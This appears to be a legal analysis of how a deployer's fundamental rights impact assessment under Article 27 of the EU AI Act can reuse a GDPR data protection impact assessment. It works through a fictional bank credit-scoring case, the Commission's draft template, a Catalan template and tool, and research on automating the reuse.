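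Public authorities have a further reason to keep the results apart. Their entry in the EU database must summarise the FRIA's findings and, where applicable, the DPIA, and Section C of Annex VIII lists the two summaries separately. The separate listing may suggest that legislators expected two sets of results, but it is not a strong argument for separate assessments, because an authority can write two summaries of one document as long as it knows which findings belong to which assessment. Police, migration and border authorities register their biometric, law enforcement and migration systems in a non-public section of the database and supply neither summary.

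### When the deployer is not the controller

A single assessment is easiest when one organisation has both duties, but the duties can fall on different organisations. For example, national law might make the education ministry the controller for an AI system that ranks applicants to public schools, while each school uses the system under its own authority. The ministry must then carry out the DPIA, and each school must carry out a FRIA.

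Article 27(4) refers to "the data protection impact assessment conducted pursuant to Article 35" and doesn't require the deployer to have conducted it. A school can therefore refer to the ministry's DPIA if it can obtain a copy, but Article 27 doesn't entitle it to one. The GDPR requires processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, to help the controller with its DPIA, but it doesn't require controllers to help deployers with their FRIAs.

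The ministry's DPIA is also unlikely to describe who at a particular school can question a ranking, or where a rejected child's parents can complain. The school would have to write those parts itself. The ministry and the schools could agree on a joint document, but each would remain responsible for its own legal duty, and a school couldn't excuse a missing element by blaming the ministry.

### Using a FRIA in a DPIA

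Article 27(4) covers reuse only from the DPIA to the FRIA. A bank that finishes its FRIA first may want to do the reverse, for example by listing the human oversight described in the FRIA as a safeguard in its DPIA.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The 2026 reform rewrote the paragraph but kept this rule. Its two exceptions concern the use of sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a) and of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision (Article 59). Neither exception covers impact assessments. The AI Act therefore can't excuse a controller from any part of its DPIA, and completing a FRIA is no defence for failing to carry out a required DPIA.

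The bank can still reuse parts of its FRIA in the DPIA. The GDPR doesn't prohibit a controller from using material it wrote for another purpose, so the bank can copy the passage on human oversight if it does what Article 35(7) requires. The FRIA's list of affected groups may be useful too. But no element of the FRIA covers the necessity and proportionality of the processing, so the bank will have to write that analysis for the DPIA.

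### Whether a weak DPIA spoils the FRIA

The effect of a poor DPIA on a FRIA that borrows from it should depend on what is wrong with the DPIA. Suppose the bank's DPIA says only that the developer has tested the scoring software for bias. This doesn't meet element (d), which requires the specific risks of harm to the affected groups. The condition in Article 27(4) therefore isn't satisfied, and a reference to that section leaves the FRIA incomplete. The bank could still copy the sentence, but it would have to add the missing analysis.

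Other defects in the DPIA shouldn't affect the FRIA. If the bank forgot to ask its data protection officer for advice, it broke the GDPR, but Article 27 doesn't require that advice. The DPIA may still describe the lending process accurately, and if so, the FRIA can rely on that description.

The Act doesn't specify what happens if the two authorities disagree, for example if the data protection authority finds the DPIA's risk analysis inadequate after the financial supervisor has accepted a FRIA that relies on it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that a competition authority may examine GDPR compliance when its own case requires it, but must cooperate with the data protection authorities and can't depart from their decisions on the same conduct. By analogy, a market surveillance authority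 shouldn't treat a DPIA as sound under the GDPR after the data protection authority has rejected it. It would still have to decide for itself whether the borrowed section meets Article 27, because that is a different test.

### The duplication objection

The arguments for merging the two assessments rest on an objection from the 2023 negotiations that the FRIA duplicates existing duties. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, replies that a DPIA is limited in how well it can capture AI's full impact, and that the FRIA also derives from the human rights impact assessments that companies have carried out for projects such as mines. But Mantelero argues that organisations must integrate the FRIA with the other risk assessments they have to carry out, beginning with the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires before a high-risk system goes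 on the market. Better integration would therefore reduce repetition without losing what the FRIA adds.

This is persuasive up to a point. The overlap leads to repetition only if the deployer writes the same analysis twice, which the 2026 wording makes unnecessary. The objection still has some force for a small public body whose DPIA already considers every relevant right, because it would have to complete a template, notify another authority and keep both assessments up to date. Integrating the work also does not settle whether one document is legally enough, because an organisation can run one process and produce two documents.

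### The joint guidelines

The EDPB and the Commission may answer some of these questions in the joint guidelines they are writing. In December 2024, the EDPB called for clarity on how the two laws interact. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*, reported in November that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected the guidelines in early 2026. By January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS were promising them for "later this year".

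On 18 March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that, according to an EU official, the guidelines wouldn't wait for the pending amendments to the two laws and a draft for public consultation would follow in the coming months. Parliament adopted its new Article 27(4) eight days later. Anyone drafting the section on the two assessments when the report appeared would have worked from the wording "shall complement" and would have had to revise the section later.

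The guidelines were still unfinished when the IAPP held its 2026 conference in Dublin. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides by Gintarė Pažereckaitė (a legal officer at the board), Geering and Roccia, describes them as "currently being drafted" and lists the FRIA and the DPIA among their topics. In a column written in the week of Parliament's final vote in June, Roccia adds that the guidelines "could determine" that operators may cover both assessments in one document. Roccia expected a draft soon and thought the final version possible by the end of the year.

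No draft appears to have been published since then. The EDPB's announcement of its plenary meeting on 11 November 2026 leads with data transfers to South Korea and rules for corporate groups, and its headline and summary don't mention the guidelines. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the board could publish a draft at another time.

If the guidelines accept a single document, they will support part of the single-assessment reading. They won't bind the courts, and they can't remove the GDPR's own procedures or the duty to notify the market surveillance authority. But a data protection authority would find it hard to reject a combined document for its format alone after its own board had approved the practice.

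## Reusing a DPIA in a fundamental rights assessment

In this fictional example, a bank plans to use new AI software, first sold in 2028, to score applicants for consumer loans. It expects 4,000 applications a month, and its loan officers will see each score and can decide differently. The bank has finished its DPIA, which covers the flow of applicants' data, the necessity of the processing, the risks of data breaches and unfair refusals, and the measures against both. It now has to write the FRIA.

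For each of the six elements, the bank can refer to the DPIA, copy from it or write new text. A cross-reference works best for long or confidential material, such as security measures. It should give the version and section of the DPIA, because otherwise someone could later edit the DPIA and change the FRIA without noticing. Copying works best for short passages that the bank has to extend anyway, but the bank must then keep both versions up to date.

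### The lending process (element a)

The DPIA can supply the purpose of the scoring, the sources of the data and how the data move through the bank's systems. Article 35(7) of the GDPR requires the DPIA to include a "systematic description" of the processing, so this part should be detailed enough to cross-reference.

But element (a) is about the bank's own process, and a description of data flows may leave out most of that. The bank must add what a loan officer does with the score, including whether a low score ends the application or a second officer reviews it. The bank must also say whether officers see the score before they read the file, because an officer who sees it first may be reluctant to disagree with it.

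The bank must also describe a use that fits the intended purpose the provider has set for the system. Suppose the instructions cover personal loans, but the bank also wants to use the scores to set overdraft limits. The DPIA may justify both uses under data protection law, but setting overdraft limits would still fall outside the intended purpose. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) suggests recording whether the purposes are compatible (yes or no), who checked this, when, and whether the system has changed since. The GDPR doesn't require this check, so the bank will probably have to write it up for the FRIA.

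### Period and frequency of use (element b)

The bank should write this answer from scratch. The DPIA will contain a retention period for the data, which is easy to confuse with the period of use. The bank might keep application data for five years but license the software for only three. For frequency, it could write that the software scores each application once, at about 4,000 applications a month, and add any regular rescoring of existing borrowers.

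### The people affected (element c)

The DPIA should already list the people whose data the bank processes, such as applicants, joint applicants and guarantors. Copying this list into the fundamental rights assessment is better than cross-referencing it, because the bank has to extend it and the financial supervisor shouldn't have to assemble the full list from two documents.

The bank must add people who depend on an applicant but whose data it doesn't hold. It should also divide the applicants into groups that the software may treat differently, such as young first-time borrowers, self-employed people with irregular incomes, and disabled people who live mainly on benefits. Pandit and Rintamäki would also include people whom a system might exclude. They are easy to miss because people who are never scored don't appear in the scoring data. For example, if the bank accepts applications only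 through its app, it may exclude some older customers.

### The risks of harm (element d)

The bank can cross-refer to the DPIA for the risks of data breaches, inaccurate records and excessive retention. These risks belong in the FRIA too, since privacy and data protection are fundamental rights. For discrimination, the bank has to check how specific its DPIA is.

Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 monthly applicants could afford their loans, and the software wrongly gives 180 of them a failing score. The DPIA reports this as an error rate of 6%. But the software fails 45 of the 300 who have less than a year of credit history (15%) and 135 of the other 2,700 (5%). The overall figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the error rate is three times as high for applicants with short credit histories as for the rest. That group probably includes many recent migrants and young adults. A DPIA with only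 the overall figure doesn't meet element (d), so the bank must add the breakdown.

The provider may be able to help, since its instructions under Article 13 should, where appropriate, include the system's performance for specific groups. The bank still needs to check whether those results hold for its own applicants, who may differ from the people the provider tested the software on.

The DPIA may also record that an applicant could be refused a loan without describing the consequences. Annex III lists credit scoring under access to essential services, which suggests that the FRIA should cover how a refusal affects people. Someone who can't finance a car may have to turn down a job, and someone else may borrow from a more expensive lender. The bank will probably have to write this part itself, and it should connect each harm to a group from element (c) instead of listing every conceivable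 harm.

Risk ratings need particular care because they are the controller's own judgement. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of FC Barcelona, which rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35 of the GDPR. Before the bank copies a "low" rating into its FRIA, it should check that the reasoning holds for each affected group.

### Human oversight (element e)

The DPIA probably has a section on human review, because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

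The bank can refer to that section, but it will mostly cover reviews that applicants request after a decision. Element (e) covers how the bank supervises the software while using it, according to the provider's instructions. The bank must add which staff supervise the software, what training they have, and when they may override a score or stop using the system.

Including the officers' workload would also help. If two officers handle all 4,000 applications over 20 eight-hour working days, each officer has less than five minutes per application, which leaves little time to question a score.

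The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) concluded that organisations need other safeguards alongside human oversight. It interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in five countries, and held interviews and focus groups with people whose rights are at stake. For the bank, one such safeguard would be to compare refusals between groups every month, since an officer who sees one file at a time can't spot a pattern.

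### Responding to harm and complaints (element f)

Most measures in a DPIA aim to prevent harm, whereas element (f) concerns what the bank does after harm has happened. The plan for data breaches is an exception, and the bank can include it by cross-reference.

For discrimination, the bank needs a new plan. If the gap between groups passes a set limit, the plan might require the head of lending to suspend the scores for applicants with short credit histories, and officers to reopen the refusals of the past three months. The FRIA should identify who has the power to take these steps.

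The DPIA probably helps least with complaints. It may explain how to contact the data protection officer or correct an error in the data, but an applicant who thinks the software was unfair needs someone who can reconsider the loan decision. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives consumers a right to an explanation and a review when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. The bank should therefore already have a suitable procedure, which it can describe in the FRIA even if the DPIA leaves it out.

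### The Commission's draft template

The AI Office developed the European Commission's draft template of 16 November 2026 with input from FRA. The template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so the bank could enter its answers in much the same order as above. Once the Commission finalises the template, deployers will have to use it.

The draft explanatory notice covers, among other things, when deployers must carry out a FRIA and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The guidance on that relationship could matter a good deal to the bank because it depends on the provider for test results.

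The Commission's announcement doesn't explain how the draft accepts material from a DPIA, as Article 27(5) requires. If each question had its own field for DPIA material, the bank would have to find the section of its DPIA that answers that question. A single box for the whole DPIA would be quicker to fill in, but it would also make it easier to claim that the DPIA covers everything, the abuse that European Digital Rights and its allies feared. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

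The AI Office also wants deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. They had until 4 December 2026 to express interest. If too many volunteer, the AI Office may select a balanced mix of uses, types and sizes of deployer, and member states. After adopting the template, the Commission plans to offer an automated version that deployers can fill in online on its AI Act Single Information Platform.

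Some of this answers earlier requests from ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, which had asked the Commission for a public consultation on the template and for accompanying guidance. It also wanted the Commission to require that people who carry out FRIAs have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. Article 27 contains no such requirement, and a questionnaire can't easily create one. The concern about expertise is reasonable when a deployer reuses a DPIA, because the data protection staff who wrote it may never have studied discrimination in lending.

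### The Catalan template and tool

The combined form from DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers in Catalonia, is 64 pages long. It begins with a shared part, in which the user describes the project, the personal data, the processing operations, the AI system and the organisations involved, and then works out whether each assessment is necessary. Early questions cover whether the project involves a practice the AI Act prohibits and whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results.

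After that, the form separates the two assessments. The DPIA chapter is 40 pages long and covers necessity and proportionality, the legal basis, people's rights over their data, and security. The FRIA chapter takes up the last five pages, with a planning questionnaire and a set of risk tables. It is short partly because the two assessments share the description at the start. But the index has no separate heading for complaints or for the period of use, so the bank should check its answers against Article 27(1) before relying on the form.

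In the FRIA tables, the user rates the probability of a harm and people's exposure to it, which together give the likelihood. The user also rates the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it and reverse its effects, which together give the severity. Likelihood and severity then determine the overall impact, and further tables cover risk management.

The effort rating depends partly on the deployer. The effort is low if a rejected applicant can get an officer to reconsider with one phone call, and much higher if a complaint takes six months. The bank could therefore reduce the severity of a wrong refusal by improving its complaints procedure, without changing the software.

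The DPIA chapter has separate tables for security risks, where the user estimates each risk before and after adding controls. The bank can't use those results to assess the risk of discrimination. Good encryption lowers the risk of a leak, but it doesn't make discrimination against an applicant with a short credit history less likely.

Keeping the ratings for different rights separate seems wise. If the bank rated the risk to privacy as low and the risk of discrimination as high, an average would be medium and would hide the more serious problem. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, sets out a method for researchers who receive EU funding. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, it uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across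 rights. Mantelero's note isn't official EU guidance, so the bank has no duty to follow it.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has also released a free desktop program for Windows, macOS and Linux. It rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). These are probably the four starting points used in the form (probability, exposure, gravity and effort). The bank could use either the program or the form for its analysis, but it would still have to transfer the answers to the Commission's template before notifying the supervisor.

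### Automating the reuse

Pandit and Rintamäki looked at how software could move information from a DPIA into a FRIA. They listed the information each assessment needs, drawing on the two laws and on guidance about DPIAs, and compared the lists. They found 18 kinds of input for the DPIA, such as purposes, retention periods and the use of profiling. They sorted the inputs for the FRIA into six groups, including the intended purpose, the people involved and the origins of the system.

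They found overlap in four areas: the description of the system, necessity and proportionality, risks to rights, and measures against those risks. They also cite earlier work in which they and colleagues counted 25 high-risk uses in Annex III and concluded that 22 require a DPIA and the other three may require one. If that is right, most deployers that must carry out a FRIA and are also controllers will have a DPIA to draw on.

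The overlap in the description is convincing, but the overlap in necessity and proportionality is more doubtful. Pandit and Rintamäki acknowledge that the AI Act doesn't use these terms directly. They infer the test from the reference to intended purpose in element (a), which only requires a description.

They also treat the DPIA as the broader assessment of rights, but that doesn't help a bank whose DPIA is mostly about security.

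Their list for the FRIA is too long for an ordinary deployer. Much of it comes from articles that bind providers, such as the rules on technical documentation, and it includes details of how the provider collected and labelled its training data. A bank that buys its software may never see this information, and Article 27(1) doesn't require the bank to obtain it.

Pandit and Rintamäki then divide the FRIA into five stages. The tool would establish whether the deployer needs a FRIA, import material from a DPIA, gather the remaining information, help identify the effects on rights, and notify the authority. At the import stage, the user could enter the DPIA's results by hand, or the software could extract them if both documents used a common format. They illustrate the effects on rights with an automated passport gate that fails to recognise some travellers because of their race. If the airport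 offers no human alternative, the failure limits these travellers' freedom of movement and right to non-discrimination. The remedy is to fix the bias and provide a staffed desk.

Pandit and Rintamäki designed the tool but didn't build it or test it on a real DPIA, and they left a detailed comparison of the two laws for later work. They worked from the 2024 wording and took its phrase "shall complement" to let the deployer either feed a finished DPIA into the FRIA or carry out both at the same time. The phrase has since been removed, but nothing in the new wording prevents either approach.

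The 2026 wording suits their import stage fairly well, since it now expressly allows a deployer to include parts of its DPIA. But a tool would need an extra function for cross-references, to record which version of the DPIA the bank cited and warn the bank when that section changed. So far the Commission has promised something more modest, an online form that is easy to fill in. Its announcement doesn't mention extracting anything from a DPIA.

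### A common DPIA template

Extracting information from DPIAs would be easier if they shared a format. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a common EU template and method for DPIAs. The proposal is part of a bill, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would amend the GDPR. The EDPB would prepare the template and the Commission would adopt it.

If deployers used a common DPIA template, the FRIA questionnaire could refer them all to the same numbered section, for example the list of data subjects for element (c), and supervisors would know where to look. But a DPIA template has to work for a shop's security cameras as well as for credit scoring, so it is unlikely to include questions about how loan officers use a score or who reopens a wrongly refused application. The EDPB and the AI Office could cover these points by adding an optional AI section to the DPIA template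 with the same questions as the FRIA.
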